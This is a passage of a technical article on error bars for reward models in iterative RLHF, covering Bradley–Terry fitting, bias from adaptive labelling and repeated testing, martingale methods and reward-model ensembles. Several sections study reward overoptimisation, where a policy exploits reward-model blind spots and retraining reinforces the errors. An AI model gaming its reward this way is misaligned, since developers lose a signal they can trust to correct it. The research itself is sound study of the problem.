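# Trustworthy uncertainty for reward models during continual training

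## Reward models in continual training and what can be uncertain about them

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. The reward model replaces human judges during this training because the language model produces far more text than anyone could read. Researchers call the language model in this setting the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

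A reward model's score is based on a limited number of judgements, so it can be wrong, and an error bar should show by how much. Ordinary error bars assume that nobody used earlier results to choose what data to collect or when to stop. Continual training breaks that assumption because developers repeatedly optimise the policy, collect new comparisons on its outputs and update the reward model, so each round's results shape the next round's data. Confidence sequences and e-values are two statistical tools for data that people monitor and act on as it arrives. What they could offer a reward model depends on which quantity the error bar should cover, and there is more than one candidate.

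### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The labeller preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date.

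To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

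The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training runs this backwards. The reward model $\hat r$ predicts a probability for every comparison in the dataset, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big),$$

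where $y^+$ is the response the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. Suppose the model scores two responses 1 apart. If the person picks the higher-scoring one, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and the update pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the person picks the other, the loss is about 1.31 and the update pulls the scores together, harder. With many labels on the same pair, the pushes balance when the predicted percentage matches the actual one.

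The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The other layers turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the new last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that if the features stay fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression on feature differences. Statisticians have long known how to put error bars on such a fit, provided the data meet the method's assumptions.

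### Only differences count

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same, because the 10 cancels. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ imply the same preferences, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In statistical terms, comparisons *identify* only reward differences, and no amount of extra data would reveal the level. So if a poem scores 4 and a recipe scores 2, the poem doesn't necessarily answer its prompt better than the recipe answers its own. Even differences need some support in the data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

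Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the policy, which only chooses among responses to the same prompt, but it can affect error bars. Suppose two reward models are trained on the same data, and one scores a pair of responses 5 and 4 while the other scores them 1 and 0. Their scores for each response are 4 points apart, but they agree exactly on the difference between the responses, which is all the data can determine. The reward of a response therefore has meaning only relative to another response to the same prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, treats this as a practical problem and adds a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero, because otherwise the spread between models may reflect only arbitrary constants.

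### One round of the loop

In its simplest form RLHF is a single pass: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, optimise the policy, stop. In production that is rare, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because teams keep revising both the preference data and the reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama series among the systems that have used repeated rounds. A round goes roughly like this:

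1. Optimise the policy against the current reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.
2. Draw prompts and sample several responses to each from the new policy.
3. Choose which pairs of responses to show to people.
4. Collect the labels.
5. Update the reward model on the enlarged dataset, and go back to the top.

The penalty in the opening step matters more than it may seem to. The policy $\pi$ maximises

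$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,\hat r(x,y) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (typically the language model before any RLHF), KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales. With $\tau = 1$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7. With $\tau = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. A modest error in the score can thus become a huge change in what the policy writes, and this is how training arrives at overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

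Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran the loop at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each round takes 64 prompts and samples 16 responses to each, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. A hundred small networks on top of the reward model each predict which response in a pair would win, and the algorithm sends the pair on which their predictions vary most to be labeled. After 64 labels, it updates the reward model and then the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a single-pass baseline that used 200,000.

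That is a large saving, and it shows why developers want the loop. But a simulator made the choices in place of people. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a larger reward model's scores into random choices, so the Bradley–Terry assumption held by construction. The penalty also differed from the textbook one because it tied the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters, which drifts along with the policy.

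Continual training can also use signals other than pairwise labels. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes training the company's coding model on signals from users' interactions, with a new checkpoint every five hours.

### Missing knowledge and disagreement

A reward model that predicts a 50% chance for each of two responses may be in either of two quite different situations.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response spent 356 words on considerations, while the other used 53 words and left the matter to personal taste. Some people like the thorough answer and some like the short one. Asking a thousand more people would measure the split more exactly but wouldn't remove it. This is labeller noise, or disagreement, which the literature often calls *aleatoric* uncertainty.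 Labellers diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of this to taste or unclear prompts, not to mistakes.

Suppose a reward model has to compare two answers to a legal question in Welsh, but its training data contained no Welsh. Welsh-speaking lawyers might agree almost unanimously on the better answer, and a few hundred labels could fix the model's lack of knowledge. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. The experiments in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) imitate noise by swapping labels in the training data, and missing knowledge by using unfamiliar test data.

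*RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. With the label coded as 1 or 0, its total variance is the variance of the predicted probability across all plausible reward models (the epistemic part) plus the label's variance within each model, averaged over the models (the noise). If every plausible model predicts 50% for the necklaces, the epistemic part is 0 and the noise is 0.25. If half the plausible models predict 90% for the Welsh answers and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 is noise. Buying labels therefore makes sense for the Welsh pair and is mostly a waste for the necklaces.

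This bookkeeping is only as reliable as the Bradley–Terry assumption. Under that model, a 50–50 split means a reward difference of zero, whether the labellers were all indifferent or were evenly divided between strong opposing preferences. A fitted reward model may not even reflect the split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

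### Four things an error bar could be about

An error bar for a reward model might describe uncertainty in its *parameters*, such as the weights in the last layer. Classical theory starts with parameters because, when the features are fixed and the data are well behaved, the estimated weights follow a known bell-shaped distribution around the true ones. When training a policy, however, the weights matter only because of the scores they produce.

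The *reward difference for one pair*, $r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$, is closer to how a reward model is used. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a confidence interval for this difference and a test of whether it is zero. They assume that the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, that the features are known and fixed, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A training loop with a changing policy conflicts with the independence assumption.

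Preference data can determine a reward difference precisely while leaving the model's parameters very uncertain. Suppose a reward model uses only two features, length and bullet points, with weights $a$ and $b$. Suppose also that in every labelled pair, one response has one more unit of both length and bullet points than the other, and that people pick it 73% of the time over tens of thousands of pairs. The data then show that $a+b$, which is the reward difference for every pair of this type, is very close to 1. They don't determine $a$ and $b$ separately, because $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(3,-2)$ all fit equally well. This is harmless until the next policy starts writing long answers without bullet points. If two such answers differ by one unit of length, their reward difference is $a$, which could be 3, 0.5 or negative, but the reward model will still output a number for it.

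A third candidate is the *average error over the current policy's outputs*. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in round $t$ and $\hat r_t$ the reward model, and write

$$\mathrm{Err}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_t(\cdot|x)}\big[\text{error of } \hat r_t \text{ on } (x, y_1, y_2)\big],$$

where the error might be the chance that the reward model and a labeller rank the pair differently. The policy's own distribution belongs in the definition. During training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may mislead, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns. It also means that the target itself moves from round to round.

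We can estimate a reward model's average error well without knowing the reward difference for a particular pair of responses, and vice versa. Suppose people label 1,000 random pairs from the current policy and the reward model disagrees with them on 200. Its disagreement rate is then 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. But if Welsh prompts make up 0.5% of the traffic, the reward model could be wrong about every Welsh pair and add only half a percentage point to that average. If instead 400 people label one pair and 292 prefer the same response, the reward difference for that pair is between about 0.8 and 1.2, but we know no more about the average error than before.

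The last quantity is the *policy's true value*, the average true reward of its responses, $V(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi_t(\cdot|x)}[r^*(x,y)]$. Only differences in reward are identified, so people measure this value against a baseline policy, often as a win rate, as Asghari and colleagues do. A win rate is a slightly different quantity, because a policy can win by a little on most prompts, lose by a lot on a few, and end up with the lower average reward. People can estimate a win rate without a reward model. If they prefer the new policy's response on 600 of 1,000 random prompts, its win rate is 60%, give or take 3 points, however bad the reward model was.

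A reward model's average error is only loosely related to the quality of the policy it trains. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

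Their theory offers a reason. In one toy case, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more likely response has 0.8, and all others have −1. A policy trained on the true rewards concentrates on the mediocre response and stays there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The toy policy is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that a guarantee on average error does not by itself guarantee value.

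Different decisions need error bars on different targets. A rule that keeps the policy away from a doubtful response needs an error bar on the reward difference for that response, while a rule for pausing training could use one on the average error. Liu, Shi and Sun give a similar list of possible targets. They say it is "largely open" how to do inference that stays valid when comparisons arrive adaptively, prompts are uneven and labellers differ. The question is which of the four targets can have a guarantee during continual training. Such a guarantee would give a stated probability, say 95%, that the error bar contains the true value in every round at once, whatever data the earlier rounds led the developers to collect and whenever they decide to stop.

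## How a retraining loop breaks ordinary confidence intervals

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works if developers fix the number of labels in advance and draw the response pairs independently from the distribution that the interval should describe. Continual training can violate all three conditions, because developers use earlier results to decide which pairs to label and when to stop, while the policy moves away from the responses that people labelled. These problems have different remedies.

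### Choosing what to label by past results

Suppose a developer compares two response styles, A and B, with a fixed baseline, and each style truly wins 50% of the time. The developer buys one label for each style, then spends a third label on whichever style did better, or on A if they tied. Four opening results are equally likely:

| Label for A | Label for B | Third label goes to | A's expected final average |
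|---|---|---|---|
| win | win | A | 75% |
| win | loss | A | 75% |
| loss | loss | A | 25% |
| loss | win | B | 0% |

The last column averages 43.75%, although A's true win rate is 50%. B's average is also 43.75%. Both styles look worse than they are, even though every label was fair. If A's first label is a win, A gets another label, which tends to pull its average back towards 50%. If A's first label is a loss and B's is a win, A gets no more labels and its average stays at zero.

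*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) works out this example for any pair of true win rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. A's bias is $-\tfrac12\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\mu_B$, which is $-1/16$ when both rates are one half. The paper also proves that sample averages are too low, on average, under any collection rule that meets two conditions. First, a better record never makes an option less likely to get the next sample. Second, the record of an option that isn't chosen doesn't affect the choice among the others. Most standard *bandit algorithms*, which divide trials among options with unknown payoffs, meet both conditions. These include upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules, which give a bonus to options with few trials, and Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

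Policy optimisation acts much like a bandit algorithm. A response style with high scores becomes more common and collects more labels, while one that scores low early on by chance becomes rare and collects few. The theorem doesn't cover every labelling rule, though. Asghari and colleagues requested labels for the pairs on which their networks' predictions varied most. That rule doesn't favour high-scoring styles, so the theorem doesn't give the direction of any bias.

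Inverse-probability weighting, a well-known way to remove the bias, doesn't make the ordinary confidence interval valid. It divides each outcome by the probability that the experiment would choose that option. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulated a million trials of two identical options. The first half of the trials were split evenly, and in the second half 90% went to whichever option was ahead. The plain average was biased downwards, and the weighting removed that bias. But the weighting gives an option's later outcomes a weight of about 1.1 if it was ahead at half-time and 10 if it was behind, which makes the variance of the estimate almost four times as large for an option that was behind. Over many runs, the errors therefore follow a blend of a narrow curve and a wide one, whereas the 1.96 used to calculate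 an ordinary 95% interval assumes a single bell curve.

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, trace such failures to one condition. An estimate essentially needs a total variance that is predictable in advance to follow a bell curve, and the variance isn't predictable if the design will react to results nobody has seen yet. A little adaptivity can be harmless. In their example, an experimenter tries two equally good options at random for a while and then mostly sticks with the leader. The plain average of an option's results still follows a bell curve if the random phase takes up a vanishing share of the experiment, but not if it takes up half.

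The problem arises mainly when options are equally good. In *Inference for Batched Bandits*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) studied the least-squares estimate of the difference between two options, which is the difference between their averages. The data arrive in batches, and each batch's assignments depend on the batches before it. As the batches grow, the estimate's errors approach a bell curve if one option is truly better, but not if the two are equally good. Zhang, Janson and Murphy proved this for Thompson sampling, UCB and the rule that usually picks the leader and otherwise picks at random.

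The proof needs only two batches. The first is split evenly between the two options, and the second assigns A with the estimated probability that A is better, based on the first batch. When A is better, a large first batch pushes this probability to its upper limit, so the number of trials A will get is predictable. When the options tie, the probability is as likely to land near 10% as near 50% or 90%, however large the first batch is. The same chance variation in the first batch then affects both the sample sizes and the averages.

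Exact ties are rare, but in the simulations ordinary intervals also missed the true value too often when the gap between options was small compared with the noise. Near-ties are probably common late in RLHF, because by then the policy has stopped producing most of the responses that score clearly worse. The theorem is about least squares, so it doesn't automatically apply to a Bradley–Terry fit, which is a logistic regression. But Zhang, Janson and Murphy suggest that the failure extends to a wider family of standard estimators.

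To fix this, they estimate the difference separately in each batch, divide it by that batch's standard error, and then combine the batches. Within a batch the assignment probability is already fixed, so the batch behaves like an ordinary experiment. A training round could serve as a batch, provided it is large and no option's probability shrinks too fast.

For UCB rules, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, have now worked out how large the bias is. The classic rule, UCB1, picks the option with the highest sum of its average and a bonus, $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, after $t$ trials in total and $n$ of that option. Take an option that ties for best with others, making $m$ in all, and whose outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual $z$-statistic (the estimate's error divided by its standard error) should average zero. After $T$ trials it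 averages about

$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log T}}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big).$$

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so more data hardly helps. With three tied options and $\sigma = 0.99$, a 5% test of whether an option is worse than some benchmark gives false positives 6.8% of the time after 1,000 trials and still 6.6% after 10,000. A test of whether the option is better rejects too rarely. In a two-sided test the two errors cancel to leading order, so a symmetric interval has about the right coverage.

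The estimate for a uniquely best option has almost no bias, and for clearly inferior options the bias is small relative to the standard error. Exploring more also reduces the bias, but within the UCB family, halving it means losing about four times as much reward to inferior options. Wang and colleagues restrict their analysis to rules whose sample sizes stabilize, which excludes Thompson sampling. For the rules they cover, a false-positive rate of 6.8% instead of the nominal 5% is a minor problem, much less harmful than repeated checking.

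### Looking often and stopping when satisfied

Suppose two frozen checkpoints of a policy are equally good, and a developer buys comparisons between them in equal batches. After each batch, the developer runs a significance test at the 5% level on all the labels so far. If the result is significant, the developer declares a winner and stops; otherwise, they buy another batch.

Statisticians who worked on clinical trials knew this problem well by the 1970s, since doctors want to end a trial early if one treatment is clearly better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive for a normally distributed outcome with known variance:

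| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Even one extra look at the halfway point raises the risk from 5% to 8%, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also notes. The same error rates apply to confidence intervals. If the developer reports a 95% interval at each of ten looks, the chance that all ten contain the true value is 81%.

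Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time, but the figure in the table is only 14% because successive looks share most of their data. This overlap also makes the risk climb slowly later on. The risk never stops climbing, though, because earlier data become a smaller share of the total. Once the data have grown a hundredfold, the old data make up only 1% of the total, and the developer has a nearly fresh 5% chance of a false positive. If the data grow without limit, such chances keep arising and a false positive eventually occurs.

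Continual training creates many opportunities to check the accumulated data. Cursor's coding model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 100 in three weeks. Someone might test at every checkpoint whether users prefer short explanations to long ones. If users actually had no preference, the chance of at least one false finding in those three weeks would be 37%.

Stopping once the results look good also biases the estimate, usually upward. Suppose a response style wins 50% of the time, and a developer stops after one label if it is a win and after two if it isn't. The recorded win rate will be 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%. Stopping on a win pushes the average above the true rate, whereas favouring winners when choosing what to label pushed it below. In a loop that does both, nobody can tell from the final average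 alone which effect was larger.

A developer who knows the number of looks in advance can easily correct for them by dividing the 5% error budget among them. Running each of ten tests at the 0.5% level, for example, keeps the total risk to at most 5%. Clinical trials use less conservative versions of this idea, with a few planned looks at equal intervals. But continual training often has no planned last round, and dividing 5% equally among an unlimited number of looks leaves nothing for each.

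### When the policy leaves the reward model's data

Overoptimisation differs from the earlier problems because the labels describe responses that the policy no longer writes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, optimised policies against these, and tracked both scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

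$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. They chose that formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models overoptimised less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. More data helped after that, but they found no clean law for how much, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still points out. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any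 given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise varies as much as the reward does. High scores are then partly luck, and each extra point of score brings only half a point of true reward on average, but the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the reward model's errors must follow a pattern that the policy can exploit. An ordinary error bar could easily miss such a pattern. The reward models in these experiments stayed fixed during optimisation, so their accuracy on a test set from the initial policy was the same when true reward peaked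 and long after it had started to fall.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited labels wouldn't solve this if they all describe the initial policy's responses. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and then like them less and less, while the reward model can only give a fixed number of points per word. Trained on answers of 50 to 200 words, it learns to give positive points per word. That is the best fit to those answers, so even a million more labels on them wouldn't change it. Once the policy writes answers of 600 words, the best fit is a negative number of points per word.

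In general, as the data grow, training approaches the parameters that minimise the average loss on the initial policy's responses, but the right parameters for the current policy are those that minimise the average loss on its own responses. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, these two sets of parameters generally differ. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, because it doesn't approach the right answer however much data it gets. A confidence interval around it would shrink onto the wrong value. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, and its data covered every response a policy might produce, the same parameters would be best for all policies.

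Ackermann and colleagues propose to reuse the old labels with new weights. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi_t$ the current one. Each comparison's loss gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y^+|x)\,\pi_t(y^-|x)}{\pi_1(y^+|x)\,\pi_1(y^-|x)}.$$

A pair gets more weight the more likely the current policy is to generate it, compared with the policy that produced the old data. The probabilities of the prompt and the label appear in both the numerator and denominator of each weight, so they cancel. With these weights, the average loss on the old data has the same expected value as the loss on the current policy's outputs, and the estimate becomes consistent again.

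The weights can become too large for the paper's error bound to be useful. The bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if that weight is ten times as large, keeping the same bound requires a hundred times as many labels. Suppose the current policy gives each word piece in a 200-piece response just 5% more probability than the initial policy did. The ratio for that response is about 17,000, and for a pair of such responses it is about 300 million. The theory also requires $\pi_1$ to give some probability to every response $\pi_t$ can produce. Language models formally satisfy this because they give every response some probability, but a response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ will almost certainly not appear in the dataset.

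In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as judge, the share of summaries that beat the reference still rose from 62.9% under PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to 73.6%, with no new labels. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and the judging, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

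It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the weighting, because the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the moving reference point scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The experiments therefore support the full method better than they support the idea that old labels can replace new ones.

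### Retraining on fresh labels

The obvious alternative is to collect labels on the current policy's outputs, as continual training already does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds, using eight random seeds for nearly every setting. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels.

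Fresh labels reduced overoptimisation. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted from its original version each time, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

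The results depended heavily on how each round reused earlier data and models. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds didn't work as well as pooling the data, at least with the smaller reward models. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

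Pooling the labels from all four policies gives the reward model more to learn from and makes the best training set, but it complicates error bars. An error rate computed on the pooled labels describes a mixture of the four policies, three of which are no longer in use, so it is not the right measure of the current error.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about retraining. They point out that the policy's outputs have two effects. They earn a score now, and they become training data that change later scores. Standard RLHF optimises only the immediate score. A policy that took both effects into account would maximise

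$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

The second part is the *parameter-steering* term. $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if this response had slightly more weight in its training data. $\bar g$ describes how a parameter shift changes the average score of the policy's outputs. Their inner product measures how much training on this response would raise or lower the policy's future scores.

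Suppose the reward model gives a bad response 5 points when it deserves 1. After people label it, retraining will lower its score and probably the scores of similar responses too. The steering term is then negative, so a policy trained with it would avoid the response. Standard training omits the term, so the policy learns to produce the response for its 5 points. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*, in which the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting data reinforces the errors. The steering term also rewards responses whose labels would raise later scores, so adding it to the objective is only safe if the labels are right.

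Retraining on correct labels can reinforce an error if the reward model isn't flexible enough to fix it. This matches the paper's small-scale tests, where collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger one often helped a great deal. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of large neural networks.

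For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations against a reward model with only its last layer trainable. They then compared policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to invite common misconceptions, with another language model as judge. Adding a simplified steering term gave 440 wins, 256 losses and 121 ties against standard training. But this version had to query the source of the true preferences while choosing responses, which is normally impractical for a developer. A version without that access had 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties, a win rate of only 55% excluding ties, so the practical benefit is small so far.

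*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the same dynamics. It shows that, under certain local conditions, a policy that overoptimises a reward model also moves towards responses on which the reward model's loss is high. The policy therefore finds hard examples without a separate search, and training on them can correct the reward model. The two papers differ mainly on whether the reward model can learn from these examples. Neither paper gives a reason to trust the reward model's old error bars on the policy's new outputs.

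### What martingale methods can repair

Choosing what to label and stopping early both bias the average, but the sum of the surprises still has an expected value of zero, where each surprise is a label's result minus the true probability of a win. In the example with styles A and B, a win counts as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5. A's total averages +0.5 after an opening win and −0.5 after an opening loss, whichever style gets the third label, so its expected value is zero. In the example where the developer stops on a win, the total is +0.5 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, which also averages zero. Bias appears only when the total is divided by a number of labels that depends on the results.

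A running total is called a *martingale* if its expected next change is always zero, given everything that has happened so far. The developer may use any past result to decide which pair to label next, or whether to continue, and the total remains a martingale as long as the next label is a fair draw for the chosen pair. Methods built on martingales use results such as Ville's inequality to bound how far the total is ever likely to stray, then turn that bound into an interval for the true value. They don't require a bell curve or a fixed sample size, so they can solve both problems, but their intervals are wider. In simulations by Zhang, Janson and Murphy, a test based on a martingale bound had very low power, meaning that it usually failed to detect a real difference that less cautious methods found.

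No such method can correct for policy drift by itself. If 1,000 labels on the first policy's outputs put the reward model's disagreement rate at 20%, a valid interval around that figure stays valid, but only for the first policy's outputs. By the fifth round, the rate on the policy's new outputs could be 5% or 50%, and the old labels would be the same in either case. To measure the current error, someone has to label current outputs, drawn at random with known probabilities, and do so again as the policy changes. The alternative is to assume enough about the reward to infer the current error from old labels, for instance that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Ackermann and colleagues begin their argument with the case where such an assumption is false.

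## Ensembles of reward models and what their disagreement measures

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job. Developers use the average of the models' scores as the reward and the disagreement between the scores as the error bar. Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. They need no new labels, so developers can compute the disagreement for any response the current policy writes, however far the policy has drifted. However, the scores can all be wrong even when they agree.

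If $K$ members give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the ensemble's mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar r = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

The usual interval, which *RewardUQ* also uses, is $\bar r \pm \beta s$. The developer chooses $\beta$, and no theorem determines which value would give 95% coverage.

### Where the members get their differences

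Identical copies of a reward model would never disagree, so something has to vary between the members. The main variants differ in how much the members share:

| Variant | What all members share | What makes them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full models, pretrained separately | Sources of text and preference data | Random starting weights and text sample, from pretraining onwards |
| Full models from one pretrained model | The above and the pretrained weights | Random last layer, order of the data, sometimes resampled data |
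| Low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model) | The frozen model | Random start of each adapter, order of the data |
| Separate heads (small final networks) | All the layers below the head | Random start of each head |
| Dropout (switching off random units on each pass) | All the weights | Which units are off |

Sharing saves memory but limits what the members can disagree about. If the shared layers turn a correct proof and a subtly wrong one into almost the same features, every linear head with weights of ordinary size will score them almost equally. Adapters change the features, which may be why they resisted reward hacking better than linear heads in earlier work that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews. Dropout members start from the same weights, and *BatchEnsemble* (2020) found them much less diverse than separately initialised networks when training data were limited.

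Ensembles that need little compute can still work. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a single 1.3-billion-parameter model with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*). Using a larger model to judge true reward, they found that policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on three full reward models. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, to keep the heads from all converging on the same solution.

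### Two traps in a five-member ensemble

Suppose a prompt has three responses. B is a short, correct answer. A is the same answer with a helpful example, and its true reward is 1 point higher than B's. C is a long bulleted list that avoids the question, and its true reward is 1 point lower than B's. Five reward models score them as follows:

| Member | A | B | C | A − B | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
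| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | −3 | −4 | −2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
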